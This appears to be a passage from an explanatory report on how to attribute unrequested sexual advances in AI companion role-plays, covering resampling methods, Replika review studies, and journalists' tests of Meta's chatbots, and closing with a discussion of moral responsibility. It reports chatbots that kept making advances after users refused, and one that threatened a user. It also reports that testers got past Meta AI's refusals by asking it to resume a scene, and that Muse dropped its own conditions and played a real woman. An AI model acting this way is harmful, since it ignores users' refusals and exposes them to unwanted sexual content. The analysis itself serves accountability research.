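Macar and colleagues observed this kind of carry-over in multiple-choice questions. They told a model that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer, and selected reasoning that followed this hint without mentioning it. They then copied the opening of that reasoning into a prompt without the hint. The more of it they copied, the more often the model chose the wrong answer. The hint's influence had built up gradually over many sentences, and it remained after the hint was removed.

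In the mapmakers role-play, the investigator can test the effect of the word "devoted" in two ways. Deleting it while keeping turns 3 to 11 unchanged measures its direct effect on turn 13. Regenerating the whole role-play without it measures its total effect, and the difference between the two results is the effect it had through the earlier replies. But the regenerated role-play will diverge from the original, so the user's recorded messages may no longer fit.

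Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, tested the influence of individual replies. They took 237 conversations in which a model had failed at tasks such as coding and mathematics, replaced one earlier model reply at a time with "Acknowledged", and replayed the user's recorded messages. Most replacements made no difference, but in 63.7 percent of the conversations at least one improved the final result. This figure probably exaggerates how often earlier replies cause trouble, because the researchers chose conversations that had gone badly, where any disturbance had more room to help than to harm.

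Replacing a reply with a one-word acknowledgement would also disrupt a sea story. Macar and colleagues found that handwritten sentences, and sentences borrowed from other models, changed decisions much less than sentences the model itself generated at that point. In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored 24.5 percent of the handwritten sentences but only 11.4 percent of its own. An investigator who inserts a clumsy innocent reply may therefore underestimate how much the original reply mattered.

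That suggests a good test of the repeated advance at turn 16. Resampling turn 13 has already produced 136 innocent replies from the platform's own model. The investigator can replace the original turn 13 with some of these, keep the user's messages about land and the reef, and resample turn 16. If the rate of advances there fell from, say, 40 percent to 4 percent, the repeat would be mostly a consequence of the first advance.

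### When the rerun isn't the same conversation

By the time anyone investigates, the platform may have retired the model, and re-running the transcript on its successor would only show how the successor behaves. Behaviour can also change under the same model name. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour often varied more within the life of one release than from one release to the next, and they note that changes to the hidden instructions may explain part of this. A platform that wants to answer complaints has to keep old models and the instructions used with them.

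A user usually has neither. Someone who pastes the visible transcript into a general chatbot leaves out the hidden layers of the context and any filter. If the advance then becomes rare, any of these omissions could be the reason. The platform can tell which layers matter by running its model with and without each one. The comparison model also has to receive every layer, or the 84 percent will include the effect of the instructions.

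Deleting a turn can break the story. If the investigator removes turn 12, two of the model's replies follow each other, and the thanks disappear along with the hand. The model may respond to the gap, so a substitute of similar length is better than a deletion, and several different substitutes are better than one. Length made little difference in the replay study by Li and colleagues, where short acknowledgements improved the average score by 0.069 on a scale from 0 to 1 and acknowledgements repeated to match the original length improved it by 0.068. Length may matter more in fiction, because giving the mapmaker shorter lines also changes the character.

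Scorers' mistakes distort small rates most. Suppose a scorer catches 90 percent of real advances and wrongly flags 5 percent of innocent replies. The rate of 32 percent still appears as about 32 percent, but 5 percent appears as 9 percent, and 1 percent appears as 6 percent. These errors alone lower the model's excess fraction from 84 to 71 percent. Before scoring the full set, the investigator should have several people independently label a sample and use their labels to estimate both kinds of error.

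Human labels are also imperfect. For *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026) had 27 clinicians rate how concerning chatbots' replies to simulated patients were. Two clinicians' ratings of the same replies correlated at only 0.41, and a clinician's and an AI judge's at 0.49. An explicit advance is easier to recognise than a subtle mental-health risk, so scorers should agree more on the mapmakers, but they will still disagree about flirtatious replies near the boundary.

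The most serious problem is that the user's turns were replies to the model, which also complicates the search for drift. Suppose the model's mapmaker had caught her rival at turn 11 as the rival slipped towards the rail. The user's clasped hand would then be a natural response to that rescue, but the two-by-two comparison would still count all 7 of the hand's points as the effect of the user's turn.

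Replaying recorded messages can't detect this. Li and colleagues state that the effects their method measures leave out any change in what the user would have written next. The investigator could restart the voyage before the rescue and let a simulated user respond freely, which would show how often the model steers users into such gestures. But the simulated user's habits would affect the result. Comparing several simulated users, some warm and some brisk, would at least show how large that effect is.

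### Choosing the comparison model

A drug trial can compare a pill with a placebo, but nobody can run turn 13 without any model at all. Every figure for the model's causal share therefore depends on which model the investigator puts in its place. Suppose these alternatives produced the following rates with the clasped hand:

| Comparison | Advances | Excess fraction of the platform's model |
|---|---|---|
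| The same model before fine-tuning on companion chats | 8% | 75% |
| A rival companion app's model | 24% | 25% |
| A general-purpose assistant | 5% | 84% |
| A model that never writes sexual content | 0% | 100% |

All four figures could be accurate, because they measure different things. The comparison with the earlier version shows how much the fine-tuning added. The comparison with the rival app shows whether the platform's model is unusual among its competitors. If every companion app made frequent advances, that second comparison would not reveal a problem with any of them.

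Choosing which of these to compare the model with is partly a judgement about how a model ought to behave. A user who asked for an adventure will say that a good model would have kept to the voyage, so the general-purpose assistant is the right comparison. The platform may reply that its customers expect romance and that the rival app is the fair standard. More resampling can't settle this, because they disagree about what users are entitled to expect.

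Public comparisons of models face the same choice. For *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026), OpenAI researchers had 15 models from four companies continue the same 10,000 public conversations. Because the companies permit different content, the researchers set aside OpenAI's own categories and had an OpenAI model flag anything it judged misaligned. This left the choice of standard to the judge model, which the researchers acknowledge might favour OpenAI's models. A second judge ranked the models almost identically, but it was also an OpenAI model, so their agreement doesn't rule out a shared bias.

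The comparison model should be one that the platform could have used at the time and that can handle the role-play users ask for, because that choice is easier to defend. A model that refuses all romance will never make an unrequested advance, but it will also fail users who ask for a love story, so the investigator should test each candidate on requested romances too. The investigator should also state which model is the main comparison before seeing any results, and report the results for the other candidates alongside it.

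The same judgement affects the user's figures. When a dry chart replaces the hand, the hand's excess fraction is 22 percent. If the investigator had replaced all of turn 12 with a curt nod and the rate had fallen to 15 percent, the turn's excess fraction would be 53 percent. But using the nod as the baseline treats ordinary warmth between two characters as something the user added, and a user who wanted an adventure about a thawing rivalry could reasonably object.

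## Weighing complaints, chat logs and staged tests

Resampling turn 13 tests the model in only one scene, with one user's words. Other people's conversations can show whether the model also makes advances to users who wrote something different. If many other users complain about the mapmaker and few complain about the platform's other characters, the creator's description is the likely cause. If the complaints cover every kind of character, including ones that users set up as friends or siblings, the more likely cause is the model or the platform's hidden instructions.

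Most of this evidence comes from complaints, stored chat logs and journalists' staged tests. People complain only about the advances they disliked. Logs often lack the parts of the context that users can't see. A staged test starts from what the tester chose to write, so its results may not apply to a user who wrote something else.

### The Replika complaints

Users of the companion app Replika can set it up as a friend, a sibling, a mentor or a romantic partner. Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi collected 154,315 English reviews of the app from the US Google Play Store for *AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025). The reviews were written between September 2017 and October 2023. The researchers dropped 51,730 reviews shorter than 6 tokens or longer than 68, then used software to pick out the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 flagged 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment. The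 researchers read them all, rejected 240 and analysed the remaining 800.

They defined harassment as unwelcome sexual behaviour that makes a person feel offended, humiliated or intimidated. This depends on how the user felt about the advance and leaves open whether the user had invited it. A review could fall into several categories:

| What the reviewer complained of | Reviews | Share of the 800 |
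|---|---|---|
| Sexual behaviour that continued after objections | 177 | 22.1% |
| Unwanted photos, or requests for photos | 106 | 13.2% |
| A sexual conversation followed by a request to subscribe | 93 | 11.6% |
| Downvotes, commands to stop or relationship settings that didn't work | 85 | 10.6% |
| Sexual behaviour early in the conversation | 79 | 9.9% |
| Role-play that made the user uncomfortable | 23 | 2.9% |
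| Too little detail to classify | 317 | 39.6% |

Without the 317 vague reviews, 483 remain. Of these, 37 percent described persistence after an objection and 16 percent described early advances.

These figures are shares of complaints, so they are easy to misreport. *What Happens When a Companion Chatbot Crosses the Line?*, a summary from the researchers' own university, Drexel, misreports the first figure as "22% of users". That would be millions of people, since Replika has more than 10 million users. The 800 complaints are about 0.5 percent of the reviews collected, and that isn't the share of users who received an advance either.

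### Early advances and advances after a refusal

When an advance comes in the first few messages, the user has written almost nothing that could have caused it, and drift is an unlikely explanation. One reviewer had exchanged only six messages with Replika when it offered blurred lingerie pictures, saying it "missed" them. The user may still have contributed, for example by choosing the romantic-partner setting. But some reviewers had chosen a friend or a brother, and one had picked the brother setting specifically to avoid being flirted with.

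An early advance therefore points to the model or the platform, but it doesn't show which. The lingerie offer may have been a scripted advertisement rather than something the model wrote. The reviewers also give times from memory, and "within five minutes" could mean two messages or twenty.

When a chatbot makes a sexual advance after the user has refused, nothing the user wrote before the refusal can count as a request for it. Reviewers described saying "no" and "stop", downvoting replies, and mentioning a partner. One told Replika they were in a relationship, and it responded by threatening to tie them up.

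Persistence is weaker evidence of what caused the first advance. The first advance may have prompted the next, as with the mapmaker at turn 16, even in a model with only a weak prior. A user who started the flirting and later withdrew would make the same complaint. The 177 reviews are therefore good evidence that Replika often failed to follow its users' wishes, but weaker evidence that it turned innocent conversations sexual. The 79 early complaints are more direct evidence of the second. Some reviews may belong to both groups, so the two shares shouldn't be added.

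### What reviews leave out

None of the 800 reviews includes a transcript, so a reader can't assess what the user wrote, check whether the advance responded to a cue, or see any hidden instructions. Reviewers may also have left out embarrassing details.

Reviews can't give a rate per conversation either, because the number of complaints depends on how users react as well as on what the model does:

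complaints = users × share who receive an advance × share of those who complain about it.

Suppose two apps have a million users each. The first makes unrequested advances to 1 percent of them, and one in a hundred of those people complains. The second makes unrequested advances to 10 percent, but most of its users came for romance, so only one in a thousand of those people complains. Each app gets 100 complaints, although the second makes advances to ten times as many people.

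The researchers' filters also removed complaints. To save money, they dropped every review over 68 tokens, but longer reviews were more likely to describe how the conversation went. The sentiment filter would have removed a five-star review that mentioned unwanted flirting in passing. The researchers also checked only the reviews that GPT-3.5 had flagged. If 1 percent of the 34,065 unflagged negative reviews were real complaints, the study missed about 340. GPT-3.5 agreed well with human readers on a trial set of 500 reviews (a kappa of 0.80), so it probably didn't miss most of the complaints, but nobody has counted how many it did miss.

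Only 23 reviews concern role-play, so the study provides little evidence about a story like the mapmakers'. That number may be too low, because reviewers often didn't say what kind of conversation they were having. *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024), which examined Replika screenshots posted on Reddit, reports that sexual misconduct by the chatbot often arose from role-play.

### Replika before and after 2023

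The timing of the complaints is better evidence about their cause than the total. Complaints of sexual harassment surged around September 2022, when Replika's characters became able to send selfies, and peaked at 2.97 percent of a month's reviews when the company added erotic selfies for male characters. (The paper's text puts this peak in December 2023, after its data end, but its timeline points to December 2022.) In early 2023, after critical press coverage and an Italian ban on processing users' data, the company restricted erotic role-play, and complaints fell sharply.

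Replika's product changed, but its users can't all have changed how they wrote within a few weeks, so the timing suggests that the product was responsible for many of the complaints. The fall in harassment complaints may look larger than it was, however. *Me and My Bot* notes that many users felt the removal of erotic role-play as a real loss. If they wrote angry reviews about it, harassment complaints would have become a smaller share of all reviews even if their number hadn't changed.

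Razi, who helped lead the research, thinks the likely cause is that companies train chatbots on their users' data without screening out harmful exchanges. That is consistent with the company's chief executive's statement that by August 2021 Replika was running a version of GPT-2 fine-tuned on user feedback. The researchers also observed that Replika's users are mostly young men, whose approval might have trained the chatbot to flirt with other users too. But the researchers didn't have the training data, and the selfie feature suggests that some of the problem came from product design.

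GPT-2 dates from 2019, so the complaints are weak evidence about a current model. There is little later evidence on Replika. The company restored erotic role-play to some users a month after removing it, and in the summer of 2024 it was still advertising Replika as a partner for flirting, role-play and provocative selfies.

The newest data come from *AICompanionBench* (Ren, Ebrahimi and Ma, 2026), which drew 43,851 conversation snippets from screenshots that Replika users posted on Reddit between January 2021 and January 2026. Several language models screened the snippets for unsafe content, and a person labelled 2,123 of those that remained. The person gave about 48 percent of these the label for sexual behaviour.

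That doesn't mean Replika still makes unrequested advances half the time, or at all. The screening selected snippets that looked unsafe from screenshots that users had already thought worth posting. The researchers counted a conversation as unsafe whether the chatbot introduced a harmful topic or went along when the user did, and gave both kinds the same label. The five years also include time before and after the 2023 restrictions. Ren and colleagues have published the dataset, so someone could relabel the sexual conversations by who began them where the screenshot goes back far enough, though the average snippet has only seven messages.

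### Who introduces sex in released chat logs

Complete logs should settle more questions than reviews can, because they preserve the order of events. No study of released or donated logs appears to have counted how often the user, rather than the model, introduced sexual content first, although several have the data to do so.

In *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) examined the 777,453 English conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a 2023 collection in which people mostly tried out and compared models. OpenAI's moderation tool had labelled every message from both users and models, and it flagged 2.58 percent of the users' messages as sexual. They were studying how people treat chatbots, so they used only the labels on users' messages. Comparing those with the labels on the models' messages would show which side the tool flagged first.

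The same tool puts sexual content at 5.93 percent in *WildChat* (2024), a collection of ChatGPT conversations, over seven times its figure for violence. Users plainly requested some of that content, as in the paper's example of a long prompt ordering ChatGPT to write sexually explicit interactive fiction. But the 5.93 percent doesn't separate requests like this from unrequested sexual replies.

Neither collection contains many conversations like those on a companion app. The LMSYS conversations average fewer than two exchanges each, so hardly any reach a thirteenth turn. Users also differ from one model to another. Zeng and colleagues found that the share of opening messages flagged for harassment ranged from 0.2 to 7 percent across models, before any of the models had replied. They conclude that "uncensored" models attract hostile and explicit users. A companion app could therefore have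 far more sexual logs than a general assistant simply because its users wanted sexual content.

Conversations that users donate from companion apps are closer to the dispute but have other gaps. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) started with 553 transcripts, most of them from Character.AI. Donors chose which chats to share, and the transcripts don't include the characters' configurations, so a word like "devoted" in a configuration would be missing. The researchers wanted conversations about users' real lives, so they removed very short chats and role-plays unconnected to those lives. This left 145 transcripts and would have excluded the mapmakers' role-play.

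Other studies sort such chats by subject. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) includes topics in which the user treats the chatbot as a romantic partner and both flirt, but it does not record who started. *Illusions of Intimacy* (2025) describes users testing limits with erotic messages while chatbots "play along", but it does not count how often chatbots sent such messages first.

*The Dark Side of AI Companionship* comes closest to separating the user's instructions from the model's own tendencies. It classes 1,678 of 35,390 Replika excerpts from 2017 to 2023 as sexual misconduct. It also proposes four roles for a chatbot, based on whether the chatbot or the user began the harmful behaviour and whether the chatbot took part directly or only encouraged it. An unrequested advance would make the chatbot a "perpetrator", and joining in with a user's harmful scene would make it a "facilitator".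 However, the paper doesn't divide the 1,678 cases by role. They include advances that users rejected and conversations in which the chatbot trivialised unethical sexual practices, regardless of who raised them.

Counting who sent the first flagged message in each log would be a start, but the moderation tool's mistakes would distort the result. Suppose users began the sexual content in 800 of 1,000 conversations and the model began it in the other 200, and the tool misses 15 percent of opening sexual messages but always catches the reply. Then 120 conversations that users started would be attributed to the model, and 30 that the model started would be attributed to users. The model's share would appear to be 29 percent instead of 20. In practice the bias could be worse, because users are often less explicit than models, and a tool is more likely to miss a hint.

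People would therefore need to read a sample and grade the user's messages up to the first sexual reply. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) labels each exchange in donated ChatGPT logs by whether the chatbot steered the conversation and the user followed, whether it tried and the user didn't follow, or whether it made no attempt. The labels cover steering in general, but applied to sexual turns they would separate the advances that users took up from the ones they ignored. A platform could do this with its own logs, which also contain the hidden instructions that outsiders lack.

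### The Wall Street Journal and Meta's chatbots

In April 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that Meta's chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp would take part in sexual role-play. Its reporters had held hundreds of test conversations over several months with Meta AI, the company's own assistant, and with characters that users had created, according to Mint's reprint of the article, *Meta’s ‘digital companions’ will talk sex with users*. Much of the report concerned failures to protect minors, which Meta then took steps to address.

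According to Engadget's *Meta’s AI chatbots were reportedly able to engage in sexual conversations*, Meta called the testing "manipulative and unrepresentative of how most users engage with AI companions". A spokesman described the scenarios as "manufactured" and referred to people who spend hours manipulating the product. Meta is claiming both that the testers produced the behaviour and that ordinary users rarely encounter it, and either claim could be true without the other.

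The cause of the sexual content varies by conversation. Meta AI often refused or changed the subject, and the testers regularly got past this by asking it to return to the earlier scene. Meta is right that these requests help explain the sexual content, since the testers were asking for the scene to continue after a refusal. Those conversations also show that Meta's safeguards were weak.

The reply is weaker for some user-created characters. One opened a conversation with a joke about being "friends with benefits", before the tester could have manipulated anything. The character's creator may have written that line as its greeting, in which case it doesn't show a tendency of the model. Other characters, with overtly sexual names, tried to steer the conversation towards sexting. A tester who picked one of these had chosen a genre in which sex is likely, but that isn't a request for it.

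Internal documents quoted by TechSpot also suggest that it didn't take hours. In them, Meta's safety staff wrote that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts", even when users said they were minors. People familiar with the decision told the Journal that Meta had exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content. If so, the testers found behaviour that Meta had chosen to allow, at least with adults.

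The Journal's results can't show how often ordinary users receive advances. It reported that the "vast majority" of the popular characters it reviewed were willing to play out sexual scenarios with adults, but a willing character may never start one. Testers who hold many conversations are also likely to see even rare behavior. If a model makes an unrequested advance in only 1 percent of conversations, a tester who holds 300 of them has a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. Meta offered no figures to support its description of the tests as "unrepresentative", although it could have sampled its own logs.

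### 404 Media and Muse

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent for adults, in September 2026. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) describes it as more proactive than a typical chatbot. According to Clubic's *Meta autorise son IA à envoyer des sextos*, a Wired journalist soon got it to send explicit messages using simple requests. Because he asked for them, the messages show that Muse allows sexual content on request, but not whether it introduces such content unprompted.

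The tests that the news site 404 Media published in November are harder to judge. Cole (2026), in *'No One Is Like This'*, reports an experiment by Vanniall, an adult performer who wanted to know how Muse would treat a fan practising a conversation with her. Playing the fan, she asked Muse to act as Vanniall at a convention and added that the character "shouldn't say no to anything". Muse refused and said it would keep to a friendly meeting. When she replied that this was an adult convention and an intimate meeting, and that Muse could research what Vanniall would agree to, Muse refused again.

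She then suggested a fictional character called Vee, inspired by herself. IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women* reports that Muse agreed on condition that Vee was a distinct person, then gave Vee Vanniall's appearance. Within a few exchanges, Vee moved from ordinary conversation to aggressive flirting and sexual advances, and Muse then described an explicit encounter.

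Vanniall's setup explains much of this. By the time Vee appeared, the context contained an intimate meeting and a request for a woman who never refuses. Muse had rejected that request, but the words could still influence its replies. Anyone grading the user's messages would have to count them as at least a clear invitation to something sexual. Cole also describes Muse as accepting and escalating the fan's sexual advances, so the user was making advances too. The setup doesn't explain why Muse dropped its own conditions so quickly. Playing a recognisable real person is also a separate failure, regardless of who began the sexual content.

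Cole then ran her own test on a new account that held little information about her. She told Muse to play her at a party where she was attracted to a stranger. Muse flirted at once and supplied explicit detail after a few prompts. Cole had asked for the flirting by making attraction part of the premise. The explicit detail went further than the premise required, but whether it was unrequested depends on what she wrote in those few prompts. Muse introduced the sexual content if she was only making conversation, but followed her lead if she was flirting harder each time.

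Infobae's *IA Muse de Meta aceptó un juego de roles inapropiado* (2026) reports that Meta didn't respond to these tests. Meta had already said that Muse allows adult conversations if the user chooses them. A spokeswoman had also cited Muse's hidden instructions, which say that adult sexual expression is legal and that Muse should respect the intensity the user chooses.

That instruction offers a way to score the tests by Meta's own standard. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* sorted its sexual requests into four levels of explicitness, and a scorer could use a similar scale for both sides of a conversation, with 0 for nothing romantic:

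overshoot = level of the reply − highest level the user has reached so far.

Suppose the premise of attraction counts as level 1 and explicit sexual detail as level 3. Muse overshot by two levels if Cole's later messages stayed at level 1, but not at all if she had reached level 3 herself. The score doesn't account for withdrawal, so the scorer should reset the user's level to 0 after a refusal.

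### What a fair test would publish

Cole quotes several of Vanniall's opening prompts word for word, so readers can judge how much of the model's behavior they explain. A fair test would publish every prompt in order, with all the replies, including any the tester discarded. Newspapers are reluctant to print explicit text, and the Journal withheld the more explicit passages. But they can still publish everything the tester wrote and replace each sexual reply with a short description and a note of how explicit it was.

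Testers should also report how many times they ran each scenario and how many runs turned sexual. Three explicit conversations in three attempts would support a very different conclusion from three in ninety. Testers should record the date, the account's age and settings, the character used and anything stored in memory, because an agent like Muse can draw on earlier conversations.

Neutral controls are the most useful addition. *Can LLMs Talk 'Sex'?* published all its prompts and outputs, and it included control questions on subjects such as renewable energy. Those suit a study of whether models refuse sexual requests. For unrequested advances, the control should be the same scene without the suggestive part. Cole could have run her party again with a woman looking for her coat, and once more with the attraction but a clear limit on where it should go. Suppose she ran each version 100 times,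 with the same later messages, and got these invented results:

| Premise | Runs with explicit detail in the first five replies |
|---|---|
| She is looking for her coat | 2 |
| She is attracted to a stranger | 30 |
| She is attracted to a stranger, and the user asks for flirting only | 28 |

The first two rows would support Meta, because the sexual content would depend mostly on the attraction the tester wrote in. The third would count against the company, since asking only for flirting would have made almost no difference. With only the second row, a reader could argue either way.

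A small number of clean controls doesn't prove that a model is safe. If none of n runs turns sexual, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. Twenty clean runs are compatible with a rate as high as about 14 percent, and lowering that limit to 1 percent takes around 300. A journalist typing by hand may manage only twenty, but a company that calls a test unrepresentative can run the same prompts thousands of times and publish the results.

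## Deciding who is morally responsible

Suppose the platform runs all these tests and nobody disputes the results. The tests show that its model makes advances at turn 13 far more often than a comparison model does, that the clasped hand makes an advance slightly more likely, and that users of other characters have had the same problem. The parties agree about what caused the advance, but they can still disagree about who is to blame.

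People often cause things innocently. A dinner guest who asks after the hosts' daughter may start an argument, but nobody blames the guest for it if they had no way of knowing that she had left home that morning. The user who wrote the clasped hand is in much the same position. Even if the hand had accounted for nearly all of the advances, a warm thank-you between rivals is an ordinary thing to write, and the user had no warning of what might follow.

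A company can also cause most of the unrequested sexual content and deserve little blame. Suppose a companion app plainly asks each new user whether characters may make sexual advances, explains that they often will, and provides a switch that reliably stops them. A user agrees, never touches the switch, and later complains about turn 13. Re-running the conversation might still attribute 84 percent of the advances to the app's model, but the company told the user what to expect and gave them a way to prevent it. This defence fails if the switch doesn't work or if the warning is buried in the terms of service, where almost nobody will read it.

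### What makes someone responsible

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Matthias counts a person as responsible for an action if others can fairly ask her to explain her intentions and beliefs, or fairly resent or praise her for it. He argues that this is fair only if she had control over what she did and its consequences, knew the relevant facts, and could choose between alternatives.

Most people would extend the knowledge condition to what someone should have known. A restaurant that never checks its refrigerators can't excuse a case of food poisoning by saying it didn't know they were warm.

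Arguments about chatbots also rest on role, benefit and the ability to fix the problem. A role brings duties, so people expect a lifeguard to do more than a sunbather when a swimmer is in trouble. Someone who profits from a risk has less excuse for leaving other people to bear it. Whoever can stop a chatbot's sexual advances has a reason to do so, even if they did nothing wrong the first time.

| | User | Creator | Platform | Developer |
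|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Writes the premise and every other turn; can leave | Writes the description and greeting, then takes no part | Chooses the model, hidden instructions, filters and stop controls | Sets the model's weights |
| Knowledge | Can't see the hidden layers | Knows what "devoted" was meant to convey, but seldom what the model will do with it | Can read every layer, the logs and the complaints | Can test the model on thousands of scenes before release |
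| Role | Player | Often a hobbyist, offering a character to strangers | Seller of the service | Supplier of the model |
| Benefit | A good story | Popularity with other users | Subscriptions | Fees from platforms |
| Power to repair | Can steer or end one story | Can rewrite one character | Can change the product for everyone | Can retrain the model |

Blame depends mostly on control and knowledge. Benefiting from the story proves little by itself, since the user benefits too, but it strengthens a case based on control and knowledge. A party that has the power to repair the problem can become blameworthy over time if it doesn't use it. A platform may have had no reason to expect the first sexual advance, but a complaint gives it reason to expect another. If it then changes nothing, it is more to blame for what happens to the next user.

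Creators often know less than the table might suggest. Kieserman and colleagues found that creators on Character.AI struggled with opaque tools and often had to experiment to learn how their text affected the replies.

### Whose words they are

A platform may say that the user wrote the scene, while the user says that the model wrote the sexual advance. Both claims are about who was speaking, and the sociologist Erving Goffman thought "speaker" was too crude a word for this kind of question. *Participation* (Goodwin, 2004) explains that he distinguished the animator, who produces the talk, from the author, who constructs the words, and the principal, who is socially responsible for them. The talk may also depict a character, whom Goffman calls a figure. When a press secretary reads out a statement that a speechwriter drafted for a minister, the press secretary is the animator, the speechwriter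 the author and the minister the principal.

Storytellers complicate this by speaking for other people. Goffman (1981) points out in *Forms of Talk* that a teller has to embed the characters' words in her own. Even the "I" in an anecdote about her distant past is a figure in the story, who may hold views she has since given up. Parents do something similar when they speak for a teddy bear.

At turn 13, the platform's software is the animator because it puts the words on the screen. The model is the author in the narrow sense that it selected the words, though the creator and the user supplied some of the material. The mapmaker is the figure.

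The principal is harder to find. EMCA Wiki, a reference site for conversation researchers, describes the principal as the one whose ideas, beliefs or sentiments the words express. In everyday talk that person usually also answers for the words, so this description and Goodwin's fit the same person. At turn 13 they don't, because the user, the creator and the platform's staff don't desire the rival mapmaker. Any desire in the scene belongs to the figure, but someone may still be answerable for the line. A theatre that sells tickets for a sea adventure and stages a sex scene has to answer to its audience, although nobody who works there shares the characters' desires.

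The advance is therefore both a fictional event, in which one mapmaker propositions another, and a real one, in which a product shows sexual text to a person who asked for an adventure. Only the real one can wrong the user, and the platform is the natural candidate for its principal because it chose what to offer and on what terms.

The same distinction applies to turn 12. The user wrote the clasped hand into the story and is responsible for that, but the affection belongs to the user's character. To hold the user responsible for the advance, the platform would have to show that the user was also telling the model where to take the story next.

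Goffman meant his scheme to describe how people talk, not to test who is to blame. Calling the platform the principal is a conclusion about responsibility that still needs support from what the platform controlled and knew. The scheme does expose a bad argument on each side. One is that the user is the author of turn 13 because they wrote turn 12. The other is a company's defense that "the model wrote it", which identifies the author but not who is responsible for the words.

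### The case for holding the company responsible

Namvarpour, Pauwels and Razi, who analysed the Replika complaints, conclude in *AI-induced sexual harassment* that responsibility "rests squarely on the developers". They argue that the chatbot has no intent and no real understanding of consent, so the people who built and sold it are accountable for what it does. They take the company's flirtatious advertisements as evidence that it knew how its product behaved. They also stress that, unlike a human harasser who picks a target, one chatbot can make unwanted advances to thousands of people at once.

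Replika's website tells users that they can "teach" the chatbot to behave, with tools such as downvotes and relationship settings, according to Live Science's *Replika AI chatbot is sexually harassing users, including minors, new study claims*. Namvarpour told the site that people looking for emotional safety shouldn't have to moderate the chatbot themselves. (Replika didn't respond to the site's request for comment.)

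Matthias's account of ordinary machines helps to judge the company's claim. He argues that an operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the user because it describes what the machine will do in normal use. Everyone knows how a candle works, so someone who burns down their own house with one is responsible for the fire. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because nobody expects a candle to explode.

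Telling users that they can teach the chatbot is, in effect, telling them how to control it. If a downvote or the "friend" setting had reliably stopped the flirting, a user who ignored these tools would have had less to complain about. But the reviewers whose downvotes and settings did nothing never had that control. The Replika researchers call this an "illusion of control". It may be worse than offering no controls, because it encourages people to stay and keep trying.

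A company can foresee that some of its model's replies will contain sexual advances. AI companies often answer that nobody can trace or predict what a model will write, but that is true only of the exact words, such as those at turn 13. Similarly, a brewery that knows one in a thousand of its bottles will burst can't treat each injury as a surprise, even though it can't tell which bottle will burst. Complaints about Replika's sexual behaviour had appeared on Google Play since its release in 2017, so by 2022 the company could hardly have called new ones unforeseeable.

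The argument works less well when one company trains the model and another sells the product. By contrast, Luka, the company behind Replika, both fine-tuned its own model and ran the app. If a developer sells a general-purpose model, reports that it tends towards romance and supplies a working way to turn that off, it can reasonably blame a platform that ignored the advice. If the developer knew of the tendency and didn't disclose it, the platform has the stronger case for blaming the developer, at least until its own users start complaining.

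### The user as director

One could argue that the user is responsible for a role-play in the way a novelist is responsible for everything in a book, including what the villain says. The user picks the character, sets the premise, writes half the turns and can stop at any moment, and without the user there would be no story. Some creators explicitly hand over control, as in one popular Character.AI description where the creator tells users to "make up the situation, roleplay however you want". Kieserman and colleagues suggest that users accustomed to shaping characters and plots may see themselves as co-creators. Some of these users talk about teaching the model how real relationships work.

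A novelist chooses every word, but a role-play user discovers a sexual advance by reading it, so the comparison between them fails. The user is more like a film director, who can also be surprised by the actors. But a director has read the script and can cut a scene before anyone else sees it. The user can't read the creator's private instructions and, as the audience, has already seen the scene by the time they could cut it.

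Someone who blames the user might argue that they could have discarded the reply or closed the app, but that doesn't make them responsible for the model's advance, just as a customer who could have walked out of a bar isn't to blame for what the barman said to her. Being able to leave does give the user a duty to stop encouraging a scene they don't want, and perhaps some responsibility for what follows if they carry on enthusiastically.

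Leaving is also harder for some people than for others. The Replika researchers describe users who depended on the app for emotional support and put up with behaviour that made them uncomfortable. They compare this to "quid pro quo" harassment, in which someone has to tolerate misconduct to keep something they need. The comparison is a stretch for someone who wanted an hour's adventure and can switch apps, but it fits better for someone who has relied on one companion for months.

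*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) gives a further reason to be suspicious when people blame the user. Elish analysed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and how the media covered them. She uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people blame a human who had limited control over the system. She says that, unlike a car's crumple zone, which protects the driver, a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator. MIT Technology Review reports that the humans in her cases bore most of the blame even when the system was highly automated.

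In a role-play, the nearest human is the user, who is often the only person present and whose name appears beside half the text. The next nearest is the character's creator, whose username is attached to the character. The company behind AI Dungeon blamed the nearest human when it banned players for text they hadn't written.

Sometimes the nearest human is responsible, though. Elish is describing misplaced blame, so the idea applies only after someone has checked how much control the person had. A platform could fairly object that it gives a user who deliberately provoked an advance an excuse, but it doesn't protect a user who knew what the model would do and set out to make it happen.

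*Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* (Porsdam Mann et al., 2023) argues that people who use a language model to produce something good deserve less credit than if they had written it themselves, because it took less skill and effort. It adds that they can still deserve blame for using a model to produce something harmful, or for failing to check what it wrote. A user could therefore be to blame for a vile sea story even if they would have received little credit for a good one.

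This may look unfair to a user with a complaint. But blame in these cases depends on carelessness or bad intent, and the user who wrote about the clasped hand showed neither. They read the advance but didn't publish it or use it against anyone. The argument fits better when someone coaxes a model into writing a sexual scene about a real colleague and shares it around the office.

Companies can be tempted by the opposite asymmetry, taking credit for a chatbot's pleasant surprises but not responsibility for its unpleasant ones. A platform does this if it advertises spontaneous, lifelike characters and then attributes the unpleasant surprises to the user or to the chatbot's own autonomy. The Replika researchers accuse developers of blaming the chatbot's autonomy.

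### Dividing responsibility by layer

Several people contribute to the context, so each could be responsible for the part they control. The developer would be responsible for the model's prior, the platform for its hidden instructions and stop controls, the creator for the description, and the user for their own turns. Dividing responsibility this way fits the facts better than blaming one party for everything, and it explains how people on Reddit could blame the platform, the creator or the user and each be right about a different conversation.

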